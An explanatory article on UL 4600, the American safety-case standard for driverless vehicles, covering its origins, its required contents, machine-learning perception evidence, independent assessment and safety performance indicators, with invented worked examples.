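# UL 4600: the safety-case standard for autonomous vehicles and other autonomous products

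## Why driverless vehicles needed a new safety standard, and how UL 4600 was written

UL 4600 is a voluntary American standard for judging the safety of vehicles that drive without human supervision, such as robotaxis and driverless trucks. Its full title is *Standard for Safety for the Evaluation of Autonomous Products*. Underwriters Laboratories, a non-profit standards body, published the first edition in April 2020. Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote the original proposal.

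A developer who follows UL 4600 writes a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The standard specifies what the argument must address and how assessors should judge it. "We're not standardizing the product," Koopman said in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. "We're standardizing the safety case." UL 4600 contains no driving test, minimum mileage or list of compulsory sensors.

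### What a safety case is

Safety cases are much older than driverless cars. They grew out of industrial disasters in Britain, including the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough chemical plant explosion of 1974 and the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. Britain's Ministry of Defence later wrote safety cases into its contracts through Def Stan 00-56. The 2007 issue required contractors to produce a structured argument supported by diverse evidence, as Menon, Hawkins and colleagues explain in *An Overview of the SoBP for Software*. UL 4600 took its definition of a safety case from Def Stan 00-56, according to Koopman and Widen (2024) in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*.

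A safety case consists of a claim the developer makes, an argument that gives the reasoning for the claim, and evidence, which is the data or documents that support the reasoning. In a talk to mine-safety specialists, Fratrik and Nneji (2020), of the safety-engineering company Edge Case Research, expressed these parts as three questions: "What does safe mean?", "Why do we think it's safe?" and "Where's the data?"

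The standard's scope text (UL, 2023) includes the example of a vehicle that was not designed to drive in snow. The developer must still claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe, because snow can fall without warning during a trip. The developer might argue that the vehicle can end the trip by stopping in its lane, and that snow is so rare in the city that a few such stops add little risk. This argument needs evidence, such as local weather records to show how rare snow is and trials on a snowy track to show whether the vehicle can stop properly. If the company later moves the vehicle to a colder city, the argument fails even if the software is unchanged.

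Koopman told Mobility Engineering that an "acceptably" safe vehicle will have a low but nonzero rate of losses.

### What the existing car standards left open

Carmakers already had an international standard, ISO 26262, for the safety of electronics and software. It deals with malfunctions, such as a failed component or a software defect. It defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Engineers list the hazards that a malfunction could cause and rate each one by how severe the harm would be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where it could occur, and how easily people could keep control. They then reduce the risk accordingly. Koopman and Widen point out that this method assumes a vehicle is safe if it does exactly what its designers intended. ISO 26262 also doesn't explicitly require engineers to add up the risks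 from unrelated hazards.

A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers functions that fall short when nothing has broken. The specification may be incomplete because nobody foresaw a situation that can occur on public roads, or the technology may have reached its limits, as when a radar pulse brings back no echo or a parked van hides a child. Developers search for unknown hazardous situations until they judge the remaining risk reasonable. ISO issued a preliminary version in 2019 and the full standard in 2022. UL Solutions' *Autonomy safety and functional safety services for the automotive industry* (2024) presents it as a standard for driver assistance and emergency intervention, while Koopman and Widen read the 2022 text as also covering the driving behaviour of autonomous vehicles.

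Both standards were originally developed for cars with drivers. The engineering association SAE International grades driving automation in levels, and the upper levels reduce or remove the driver's role. At level 3, an automated driving system does all the driving in certain conditions, but a person must take over when the system prompts them to. At level 4, the system must handle those conditions without human help, and at level 5 it can drive anywhere a person could. A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions it is designed to work in, such as roads, weather, speeds and times of day.

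Accounts of UL 4600 differ on which levels of automation it covers. Mobility Engineering gives levels 4 and 5, whereas *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) gives levels 3 to 5. The difference arises from the handover to the driver at level 3. In his unofficial *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, on his blog Safe Autonomy, Koopman includes the level 3 functions that do not involve the driver. If a car is supposed to give its driver ten seconds' warning before handing over control, UL 4600 covers whether it does so, but not whether ten seconds is long enough for a human being.

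Human drivers handle many safety tasks that were never written into a vehicle's design. Koopman and Widen compare the operational design domain with the limits on an aircraft, where designers can rely on a pilot to stay out of extreme weather. A driverless car has no pilot, so the vehicle, or someone responsible for it, must refuse a trip that would leave the permitted conditions, and the vehicle must respond safely if conditions change during the trip. Because nobody on board can step in after a fault, the ISO 26262 rating for how easily people can keep control becomes hard to apply. Koopman (2025), in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, adds the problem of misuse and deliberate abuse, which a driver would normally notice and prevent.

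Some of the resulting dangers do not involve a crash. A robotaxi that cannot interpret a scene may stop, which lowers the chance of a crash but can block a fire engine behind it. Emergency services in San Francisco reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the fire department's count later reached 74. Koopman and Widen note that no case definitively led to an injury, but each one risked delaying help. These incidents came to light after the first edition of UL 4600, so they did not prompt the standard, but they illustrate why its definitions are broader than those of ISO 26262. UL 4600 counts damage to property, animals and the environment as losses. It also covers the risk of the whole "item", meaning the vehicle together with any infrastructure, services and support processes on which safety depends.

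Machine learning made safety even harder to establish. Conventional safety engineers write down requirements, then trace each one to a piece of the design and to a test. This does not work well for a neural network that recognises pedestrians, because the network learns from examples, and no engineer can fully specify how a pedestrian looks in every coat, posture and light. A good test score shows how the network performs on scenes resembling the test data, but not how it will handle scenes unlike them. Koopman and Wagner (2017), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, listed this as an unsolved technical problem, along with achieving the very high dependability that a full-scale fleet needs.

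Koopman went on to draft UL 4600, so he had an interest in the view that existing standards were not enough, but others in the industry have since come to agree. Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan (2026), in *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083*, also call ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 insufficient for levels 3 to 5, partly because machine learning behaves probabilistically.

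### From a crash in Tempe to a published standard

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted to test its automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. The system was designed not to brake in an emergency and relied on the operator in the driver's seat, who was looking at a mobile phone. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It also faulted Uber for inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators, and attributed both to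 the company's safety culture.

UL 4600 would not have settled whether that test was safe, because it excludes road testing to the extent that safety depends on a human supervisor, as it did in Tempe. But the crash was the first recorded traffic death involving an autonomous vehicle, and it was fresh in people's minds on 26 April 2018, when Michael Wagner, chief executive of Edge Case Research, spoke about the state of the industry at an event called UL Ventures Day. Afterwards Deborah Prince, a standards program manager at Underwriters Laboratories, began talking to Wagner about a project to develop a standard. Mobility Engineering, which gives this account, does not say that the crash prompted Prince to act.

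Koopman, the company's chief technology officer, became the lead technical contributor. In 2019 Koopman, Wagner (the chief executive), Uma Ferrell and Frank Fratrik presented the plan at a workshop on computer safety. They proposed that the standard should define the scope of one overarching safety case, and that both the safety case and the standard should change as experience accumulated. They also said the scheme had to include an external assessment.

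A review draft followed in October 2019, with a public webinar. Underwriters Laboratories' *UL 4600 Voting Version December 2019* (2019), the text that went to the vote, differs from the first edition only in minor ways. The organisation offered free copies to anyone for personal use.

A Standards Technical Panel voted on the standard. Mobility Engineering puts its size at 31 experts, while Yoshida (2020), writing for the trade paper EE Times, counted 32 voting members. The panel included the driverless-vehicle developers Uber, Argo AI and Aurora, the carmaker Nissan, the chipmakers Intel and Infineon, and the insurers Liberty Mutual and AXA. The US Department of Transportation, several universities and the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, also took part. Underwriters Laboratories (2020) reported that the members came from Europe and Asia as well as the United States. The panel was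 broad, but many of its members worked for companies whose products the standard would cover.

The sharpest disagreement was over who should check the finished safety case. US car companies are used to certifying their own products, and one group on the panel wanted to keep it that way, while another wanted a completely external certifier. The press account *New Standard, UL 4600, addresses evaluation of autonomous products* (embedded-analog-intelligence, 2020) reports that the Boeing 737 Max affair strengthened the argument for an external certifier, because it had cast doubt on letting company-paid employees inspect aircraft on the regulator's behalf. The panel compromised on an independent assessor, who may work for the same company if the company can argue credibly that the assessor is independent. This was weaker than the external assessment planned in 2019. Koopman called it a "first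 step" that the panel could revise if it did not work.

The panel approved the text after hundreds of comments from stakeholders, and Underwriters Laboratories published it on 1 April 2020 as an American National Standard. Most of its 281 pages contain prompt elements, which are lists of hazards, pitfalls and practices that a safety case must consider.

Two organisations use the name "UL", which causes some confusion. The non-profit that issues the standard is now called UL Standards & Engagement. UL Solutions is a separate, for-profit company that sells training and assessments for UL 4600 and other standards. Developers do not need to hire it or any other outside firm to conform. UL Solutions had a member on the panel, according to Koopman's answers on Safe Autonomy.

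### Later editions, and whether 2020 was too early

The first edition used light road vehicles as its worked example, in the hope that much of the material would also apply to other machines. The second edition came out on 15 March 2022. Underwriters Laboratories' *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022) lists changes to assessment and revised requirements for the safety case, the treatment of hazards and risks, sensors, and object tracking. A new requirement entitles occupants to get out safely on demand.

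Meanwhile, work had started on a separate standard for driverless trucks. The members concluded that trucks and cars were too similar to justify two documents, and UL Standards & Engagement's *Second Edition of UL 4600 Published* announced the merger of the two panels. The third edition of UL 4600, published on 17 March 2023, therefore added trucks, mostly through new examples. UL Solutions' *UL 4600 Edition 3 Updates Incorporate Autonomous Trucking* (2023) also mentions new requirements for how a vehicle behaves after an incident. This became an urgent concern later that year, when a robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, stopped, lost track of the person and then pulled over with the victim underneath.

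The third edition is still current. The American National Standards Institute's shop lists UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) as the most recent edition, and UL 4600 is not among the new editions that UL Standards & Engagement listed in its own shop between February and October 2026.

From the start, Koopman has had to answer the objection that the technology was too immature for a standard, and that writing one would lock in whatever engineers were using in 2020. He replies on Safe Autonomy that UL 4600 prescribes no technology or design method. A developer may use lidar (laser ranging) or do without it, as long as the safety case shows that the vehicle will detect what it needs to. Developers can omit topics that do not apply to their vehicle and add others. Koopman also expected a new edition every year or two, with a transition period during which companies could still claim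 conformance to an older one.

The first part of the reply has held up well. Trucks were added without changing the standard's structure, and nothing in the text commits a company to the sensors or software of 2020. Waiting also had drawbacks. Several industry sources told Yoshida that the ISO document then in preparation would take years to become a final standard and was too general to help carmakers in the short term. The promise of frequent revision looks weaker. More than three and a half years have passed since the third edition, and robotaxis have provided many new examples of what can go wrong in that time. The standard describes its lists as incomplete and directs design teams to add to them, so a diligent company can keep its own safety case up to date, but a company that uses only the printed lists is relying on what the panel knew in early 2023.

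## What the standard requires a safety case to contain

### Scope and exclusions

UL 4600 applies to a vehicle while it drives without human supervision. The third edition's scope text, from Underwriters Laboratories, assumes that the vehicle can get from a defined starting state to a defined end state without human help, although a passenger may choose the destination. The safety case must still address people in other roles, such as mechanics who service the sensors and pedestrians who step into the road.

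The developer also has to decide what belongs to the item. If a robotaxi can't drive safely without a mobile data connection, the connection is part of the item and the safety case must cover its failure. Koopman and Widen mention a mass stranding of robotaxis in San Francisco, attributed to a concert that overloaded the phone network in a nearby part of the city. A developer who had defined the item as the vehicle alone could have said that someone else was responsible. For trucks driving in a platoon, the item may be one truck or the whole platoon, as long as the choice doesn't make any single truck less safe.

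The standard doesn't cover human drivers' vigilance or their readiness to take back control. It requires a security plan and adds prompts about threats that may be peculiar to autonomous vehicles, but leaves most of the detail on cybersecurity to other standards. The developer must also consider physical attacks, such as somebody damaging a sensor. UL's *Intent and key principles* also excludes pass/fail criteria, acceptable risk levels, and requirements for ethical decisions about releasing a product or about how it behaves. A company that conforms must therefore still decide whether launching is right. Underwriters Laboratories told the trade site The Robot Report in 2020 that conformance does not guarantee a safe vehicle.

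### Clauses and prompt elements

Each clause states a requirement, followed by a list of prompt elements. Mobility Engineering lists four grades of prompt element: mandatory, required, highly recommended and recommended. Mandatory elements allow no exceptions. A developer may omit a required element by arguing that it does not apply to the vehicle, such as lidar faults in a car without lidar. The developer must give a reason for omitting a highly recommended element. Recommended elements are optional.

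The developer must consider the problem each prompt raises but can choose the solution. One prompt concerns black tyre treads on new black asphalt, where a camera may miss them. The developer could show that another sensor detects the treads, or that the vehicle can run over them without losing control. Another prompt concerns lightning striking a moving vehicle. One strike could disable both the main computer and its backup, so the developer would need more evidence to treat them as independent.

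The standard covers the vehicle's whole life. Early chapters deal with the safety case itself, hazards and risks, people inside and around the vehicle, and the functions that sense the road and plan the driving. Later ones cover engineering processes, dependability, data and networks, testing, lifecycle and maintenance, according to the chapter list that Koopman (2022) published with *The UL 4600 Guidebook*. They also cover software tools and bought-in or inherited components, which affect road safety because a faulty simulator can produce false test results, and a component that worked well in an older car may face conditions its makers never considered. The lifecycle material includes the handover from design to manufacturing, the supply chain and disposal. The remaining chapters cover measurement and assessment.

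The developer may organise the work differently and need not follow the order of the chapters. The first edition requires certain products of good engineering, such as a hazard log (a running record of known hazards), but accepts any reasonable method of finding the hazards. Nat Beuse, then head of safety at Uber's self-driving unit and a member of the panel, told Mobility Engineering that nobody could pick up UL 4600 and design a vehicle to it.

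### Machine learning

Engineers cannot fully verify a neural network because they cannot fully specify what it should recognise (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021, *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*). UL 4600 permits machine learning but requires the developer to argue that each learned function is good enough for its purpose.

The December 2019 voting draft contains claims about sensing, perception and machine learning. Under clause 8.4.1 of that draft, a developer who claims that perception performs acceptably must report at least its false-negative and false-positive rates. A false negative is a real object that the system misses, and a false positive is a ghost object that it reports when nothing is there. Both rates matter because a developer can usually improve one by making the other worse. A system that reports a pedestrian on weak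 evidence will miss few people, but it may brake sharply for shadows and cause a crash behind it. The draft also allows other relevant measurements and does not set a passing score.

That wording comes from the draft. The first edition made only minor changes, according to the description posted with the Internet Archive's copy of the draft, so the clause probably survived into 2020. The second edition revised the requirements for sensors and object tracking in the same chapter, according to Underwriters Laboratories' summary of changes, so the minimum may have changed too. Anyone relying on it would need to check the current edition.

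### A worked example: detecting pedestrians

Suppose a robotaxi drives on city streets at up to 50 km/h, day and night, in dry weather or light rain. Its developer claims that it detects pedestrians acceptably well in these conditions, which are its operational design domain. The vehicle and all the figures here are invented.

The developer has to give "acceptably well" a meaning. At 50 km/h the car covers about 14 metres every second. If it takes half a second to react and then slows by 6 metres per second every second, it travels 7 metres before braking and 16 while braking, so it needs 23 metres to stop. The developer adds a margin and claims that the car will recognise pedestrians near its path from 40 metres away, missing no more than 1 in 500 at that distance. This claim rests on several smaller ones:

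| Sub-claim | Evidence offered | Gap that a prompt might expose |
|---|---|---|
| The sensors can pick out a person at 40 metres | Track tests by day, at night and in light rain | Every test used clean, correctly mounted sensors |
| The software recognises the people who use these streets | False-negative and false-positive rates from recorded drives | Very few people in the recordings wore yellow |
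| The software follows each person and predicts their path | Comparison of predicted and actual paths | Few recordings show people pushing bicycles |
| The car notices when the weather exceeds its limits | Track tests in heavy artificial rain | No test began in sunshine and turned to rain |
| Detection stays this good in service | Sensor checks and a maintenance schedule | Nobody has repeated the tests since the last software update |

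The yellow-clothing example comes from Koopman and Widen, who warn that a network trained on too few people in yellow might not recognise a construction worker directing traffic as a worker, or even as a person. An average can hide this failure. If the software missed 10 of 10,000 pedestrians in the recordings, its false-negative rate would be 1 in 1,000, well within the limit. But if only 50 of those pedestrians wore yellow and all 10 misses were among them, the rate for that group would be 1 in 5. The developer would then have to collect more data and retrain the network, or withdraw the claim.

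A false-negative rate also depends on what counts as a miss. Hoss and colleagues distinguish failing to detect a road user from misjudging the person's speed or mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist. Uber's system in Tempe detected the woman but failed to predict her path, so a count of undetected objects would not have included that failure. The sub-claim about prediction therefore needs its own evidence.

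Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, would not accept a success rate for emergency fallback manoeuvres as evidence, however high, unless the developer also reported the operating conditions, the type of fault, the definition of failure and the sample size. Pedestrian detection rates should be reported with the same care.

UL 4600 can expose these gaps, but it cannot provide a proven way to close them. To count misses, testers need a more reliable record of who was on the street, and they must choose scenes that represent the dangers the car will face. Hoss and colleagues reviewed methods for both tasks in 2021 and concluded that neither problem was sufficiently solved. They also found that simulation could not replace real-world tests, because sensors' interactions with their surroundings are hard to reproduce. Two developers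 could satisfy the same clause with evidence of very different quality.

### Adding up the risks

Pedestrian detection is only one source of risk, and a vehicle with many tolerable risks may still be too dangerous. Take a vehicle with three hazards, again with invented figures, and suppose that no death falls under more than one of them:

| Hazard | Expected deaths per 100 million miles | Limit for one hazard | Result |
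|---|---:|---:|---|
| Missing a pedestrian | 0.4 | 0.5 | Pass |
| Misjudging a vehicle at a junction | 0.3 | 0.5 | Pass |
| Braking too late | 0.5 | 0.5 | Pass |
| **Total** | **1.2** | **1.0 for the whole item** | **Fail** |

A developer who checked only the individual limits would approve this vehicle. A developer could also easily evade those limits by splitting a hazard of 0.8 into two hazards of 0.4, which would both pass even though the total is unchanged.

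UL 4600 defines acceptable risk for the item as a whole, and prompt element 6.1.1.3.a covers summing the risks. Koopman and Widen report that this element is highly recommended, so a developer can justify another approach. A sum leaves out unidentified hazards, and a total of deaths does not include injuries or property damage.

### What a full safety case looks like

UL 4600 does not require a particular format for a safety case. Wagner and Carlan (2024) offer a template in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* and have published the top nine levels of its argument. They wrote it at Edge Case Research, which works for developers of autonomous vehicles, so the template also advertises the company's expertise. The template's diagrams use Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way of drawing claims, the reasoning behind them and the supporting evidence.

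The top-level claim is that the "autonomous driver" is safe enough to operate in its operational design domain. Three branches support this claim. One of them, "Live It Right", covers the organisation and its safety culture. Under this branch, a company should not launch with low standards on the promise that later updates will fix the faults. It also should not neglect well-established practice in other areas on the excuse that good practice for machine learning is still developing.

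"Engineer It Right" contains the technical argument. Engineers identify possible losses and the hazards that could lead to them, then design functions to prevent those hazards and test whether they work. Much of the evidence comes from fault trees, diagrams of how smaller failures combine to cause a hazard. Engineers can give each part of the tree a share of the total risk and compare that share with results from simulation and road tests.

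The rate at which redundant sensors fail together depends on whether their failures are independent. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000, and the car overlooks a pedestrian only if both sensors do. If the misses are independent, the car overlooks 1 pedestrian in 1,000,000. But heavy rain can impair both sensors at once, so the true rate may be far higher. The sensors' independence is therefore itself a claim that needs evidence.

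Wagner and Carlan suggest some non-technical mitigations, such as keeping vehicles away from school zones, cycle lanes and densely populated areas. "Operate It Right" argues that such controls are in place and that the fault trees match what happens on the road. Safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to claims in the safety case, supply part of the evidence.

The safety case needs all three branches because a company must decide whether to launch before its vehicles have driven far enough to measure rare crashes reliably. Wagner and Carlan propose relying on a combination of testing, rigorous engineering, safety culture and feedback from the road. This approach is reasonable, but it means the top claim is a prediction when the first driverless vehicles go into service.

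The truck developer Aurora organizes its safety case differently, under five main claims, which Wagner and Carlan map onto their three branches. Their template doesn't yet cover cybersecurity, and their company has kept its working templates for evidence private. The template also isn't tied to a specific vehicle, so readers can see how the argument fits together, but not whether any particular robotaxi has the data to support it.

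### Is the standard too long to follow?

The standard's length has put some readers off. Koopman told Mobility Engineering that people see how thick it is and assume they must do everything in it, when "you only have to do the stuff that matters." He sees the length as protection against forgetting something important.

That is a good answer to the fear that every page creates a new engineering task, but it is less convincing about the paperwork. Developers still have to read each prompt before deciding that it doesn't matter, and they have to justify omitting the more binding ones. Koopman's guidebook has about 100 pages of main text, which suggests that newcomers need help. Keeping the case current adds to the burden, and Wagner and Carlan expect that developers will need time to reach the rigour of a safety case that is updated with the vehicle.

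Shortening the standard would probably mean cutting unusual cases, which fill much of the space. An experienced team may well need a reminder about black tyre treads, even if it probably doesn't need one to test its brakes. The greater danger is that a team works through the list and stops thinking about what the list leaves out. The scope text guards against this by describing the requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient, though a hurried team may still look no further.

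### Who decides what "safe" means?

The more serious objection is to UL 4600's central definition, under which an item is safe if the risk remaining after the developer has taken precautions is acceptable "as defined by the safety case", which the developer writes. Koopman and Widen acknowledge that this gives the developer latitude, and a company could in principle choose a lenient risk target and then prove that its vehicle meets it.

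The developer must at least state a risk target and argue for it, which gives an assessor something definite to challenge. A fixed number for all developers would have been hard to justify for vehicles as different as a delivery robot and a heavy truck. But Koopman confirms on Safe Autonomy that the standard does not require a developer to publish the technical contents of its safety case, so other road users may never learn what risk the company chose for them.

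Koopman and Widen (2024) question whether any single risk target is enough. They imagine a technology that halves all road deaths while doubling pedestrian deaths. For example, a hypothetical 1,000 deaths, including 200 pedestrians, would become 500, including 400 pedestrians. Pedestrians would have good reason to object despite the lower total. Another example is a car that rolls through stop signs when it classifies the junction as clear. Even if a study found that this prevented rear-end collisions, the company would have programmed its vehicles to break the law.

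They therefore propose to define acceptable safety as meeting a set of safety constraints. A constraint is a limit that stakeholders' requirements place on risk or another aspect of the system. A limit on total risk could remain one constraint, alongside a separate limit on harm to pedestrians and a rule that the vehicle must stop at stop signs. An improvement in one would not excuse a failure in another. Constraints can also cover harms that are hard to express as crash risk. For example, a robotaxi might have to leave the traffic lane whenever a fire engine with its siren on is nearby, regardless of the collision risk its software calculates.

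The proposal would also change the definition of a safety case. UL 4600 calls for a "valid" argument, and Koopman and Widen would call for a "sound" one. In Wagner and Carlan's usage, an argument is valid if its premises would justify the conclusion, and sound if the premises are also true. The new definition would drop the reference to "a given environment", because a driverless vehicle has to respond acceptably even outside the conditions its designers planned for. Risk would include patterns of loss, such as repeated harm to one vulnerable neighbourhood, as well as single events.

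Koopman and Widen present these definitions as the start of a discussion. Koopman (2024) repeated the central ones in slides for a talk, with the same wording for "acceptable" and "safety case", and returned to the subject in 2025 in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*. The current edition of UL 4600 predates all of this work and uses the older approach.

The revision specifies what safety should include better than it specifies who should decide. It requires developers to identify the people losses might affect, and laws would supply some of the constraints. But a fire department and a robotaxi company may disagree about how much obstruction is tolerable, and the definitions do not specify whose view prevails. If the company alone writes the list of constraints, it keeps much of the freedom that made the original definition open to criticism.

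## How a safety case is checked before and after release

### Self-assessment and independent assessment

Under UL 4600, the development team checks the safety case in a self-assessment, and people independent of the team check it in an independent assessment. A developer needs both assessments to show conformance, according to *Autonomous Vehicle Technology* by UL Standards & Engagement (ULSE).

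The developer who claims that its robotaxi misses no more than 1 in 500 pedestrians at 40 metres first has its own engineers check the safety case. They look for claims that lack evidence and prompt elements skipped without a stated reason, and they judge whether the test results are good enough. They know the software better than anyone, but they have also spent years on it and want it to pass.

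In the first edition, most of the technical judgement stopped there. The independent assessor mainly audited whether the safety case was complete and traceable, as Koopman explained on Safe Autonomy in 2021. The assessor would confirm that the developer had reported its miss rate and linked it to the right claim, but might never ask whether the recordings included enough people in yellow. That question became part of the job in the second edition, because the assessor now examines the technical substance of the case as well as its form, according to Koopman's announcement of the 2022 changes. Underwriters Laboratories also renamed the team's own check from "self-audit" to "self-assessment".

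The assessor may still be an employee, although Koopman told Mobility Engineering in 2020 that he encouraged companies to use an outside firm such as TÜV or Intertek. The assessor's report states how far the safety case meets the standard's requirements but does not give the contents of the case. The assessment does not lead to a certificate. The company does not have to announce the result, and Koopman said that only "the people in the room" know about it when the assessor signs off.

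### The risk of a one-sided case

Someone who sets out to show that a vehicle is safe may collect the favourable evidence and overlook the rest. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has long criticised safety cases for encouraging this confirmation bias. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023), which sets out Waymo's method, responds to Leveson's 2020 white paper and draws from it the concern that people build a safety case after the fact to highlight what went well. It also discusses the criticism that Goal Structuring Notation encourages the bias by arranging claims in a tree and treating each one as independent of the others.

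The loss of a British military aircraft shows how badly a safety case can fail. On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes the official inquiry as saying that the work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case "missed the key dangers". His *Zen and Safety Cases* (2017) describes hot pipes at 400 degrees in the bottom of the fuselage and a history of fuel leaks that had raised no concern. The people who worked on the case had widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because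 it had flown successfully for 30 years.

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) recounts that Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be about "managing risk, not assuming safety". This would change how people write them, and it may be hard to achieve. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research showing that a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce.

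Waymo has tried to reduce the bias through the layout of its safety case and its choice of people to work on it. Favarò and colleagues put the arguments in tables instead of trees. One column states each argument's limitations, and another records the alternatives Waymo considered and why it rejected them. The safety experts who write the case are independent of the people who developed the underlying test methods, who then check that the case describes those methods correctly. Another internal reviewer looks for bias. These precautions are useful, but everyone involved works for Waymo, and explaining why you rejected an alternative is easier than searching for evidence that your car is dangerous.

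The Nimrod's adviser came from another company, so using an outside assessor is not enough by itself. What the assessor checks probably matters more, which is why the 2022 revision was a real improvement. An assessor who checks only for completeness and traceability will pass a one-sided safety case that has both. If the assessor also examines the substance, they might notice problems like the Nimrod's fuel leaks.

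Independent assessment under UL 4600 only partly answers Leveson's criticism. An assessor employed by the developer who finds a serious problem shortly before a launch may harm their career by reporting it. Outside firms face a milder form of this pressure, because the developer pays them and may hire them again. Publishing the safety case would let other engineers look for problems the assessor missed, but the standard doesn't require it. A reader who knows only that a company completed an independent assessment can't tell how thorough it was.

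### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600 also requires developers to use safety performance indicators to test the safety case against experience. The first edition defined these indicators loosely, as performance metrics specifically related to safety. In *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators*, Koopman and Kane (2021) proposed a stricter definition, in which an indicator must have a measured value, a threshold, and a claim in the safety case that is false if the value crosses the threshold. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) gives this stricter definition as the standard's own.

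Many familiar driving statistics are not safety performance indicators. Smooth cornering makes passengers comfortable but may have little to do with crashes. A camera's 1% miss rate is not an indicator on its own, because whether 1% is acceptable depends on what the other sensors detect and on what the safety case assumes about the camera. Total miles driven counts only if a claim in the safety case depends on it.

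The pedestrian claim would make a good indicator. Suppose engineers review recordings from the robotaxis' first months in service and find that the software failed to recognise 40 of 10,000 pedestrians at 40 metres. That is 1 in 250, twice the limit. Even if the cars braked in time on every occasion, the claim is false and the developer has to find out why.

A leading indicator can reveal a problem before anyone is hurt, while a lagging indicator, such as collisions, records harm that has already happened. Koopman and Kane include both, along with measures of the company's own work, such as maintenance mistakes per thousand repairs. A violation of an indicator's threshold shows that the safety case missed something or made a wrong assumption, so the company must correct the argument and, where necessary, the vehicle. Some violations may also shut a vehicle down, while others become visible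 only when engineers combine data from the whole fleet.

Measurement has to continue after release because even extensive testing can miss rare events. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, imagine a developer with 10 million miles of road testing, 100 million miles of recorded road data and 10 billion miles of simulation based on those recordings. A kind of event that happens once every 100 million miles on average has about a 37% chance of being absent from the recordings. If there were 50 such kinds, about 18 would be missing, and the developer would have had no reason to simulate them. The fleet would meet one of those 18 roughly every 5 or 6 million miles.

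Koopman and Wagner would allow a launch if the company has good reason to expect an acceptable result. They would then require it to respond to every incident, including near misses, without waiting for several fatal crashes to establish a trend. This approach is sensible, but other road users bear part of the risk while the company learns. It also relies on the company to act on bad news about its own product.

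### One serious event, or two

Serious events are rare, so engineers need some probability theory to interpret them. Suppose, as an invented example, that a safety case allows one serious event per 100 million miles and the fleet has driven 5 million miles. At the allowed rate, the expected number of events is 5 ÷ 100, or 0.05. If events occur independently and at a constant rate, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of each possible number of events. The table compares a fleet that meets the allowed rate with one that has ten times that rate.

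| Serious events in 5 million miles | Probability at the allowed rate | Probability at ten times the allowed rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 95.1% | 60.7% |
| Exactly one | 4.8% | 30.3% |
| Exactly two | 0.12% | 7.6% |

At the allowed rate, the probability of one or more events in the first 5 million miles is about 4.9%. One event is unusual, but a safe fleet could have one through bad luck. The safety case allows for one such event eventually, and it could come early. Bad luck is also a more plausible explanation when a company tracks many kinds of event. With 20 independent indicators of this type, the chance that at least one records an event over the same distance is about 63%, even if all 20 claims are true.

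The developer should still investigate the first event. It is about six times as likely in the more dangerous fleet as in the safe one, and the developer may learn more from its details than from the count. If the car hit someone because of a software fault that will recur whenever the same situation arises, the developer has to fix the fault regardless of the count.

A second event is strong evidence against the claim. The probability of two or more events at the allowed rate is about 0.12%, or 1 in 830, and exactly two events are about 64 times as likely in the more dangerous fleet. The developer should stop relying on the claim, which may mean suspending the service or restricting where the cars drive. The probability that the claim is true also depends on how good the other evidence was, so the 0.12% does not measure it. The calculation assumes that the events are independent, and that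 assumption fails if they share an unusual cause, such as one badly repaired car. The developer would have to show that this had happened.

A clean record at this stage is weak evidence of safety, because even the more dangerous fleet would have a 61% chance of completing 5 million miles without a serious event. The fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without one to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than the claim allows. In the meantime, engineers can measure near misses and other leading indicators.

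### What developers have done with the standard

Uber published its Safety Case Framework on 16 July 2019, more than eight months before the first edition of UL 4600. Uber's Nat Beuse told Mobility Engineering that Uber had a lot to contribute when work on the standard began. Uber's framework therefore can't count as a result of UL 4600, and it probably had some influence on the standard.

Waymo and Aurora both refer to UL 4600 in their accounts of how they build safety cases. UL Standards & Engagement cites both companies as examples and accepts that developers may use the standard as guidance instead of seeking certification. In Waymo's account, Favarò and colleagues quote the standard's definition of a safety case and trace their column on limitations to suggestions in the second edition, but they do not declare conformance.

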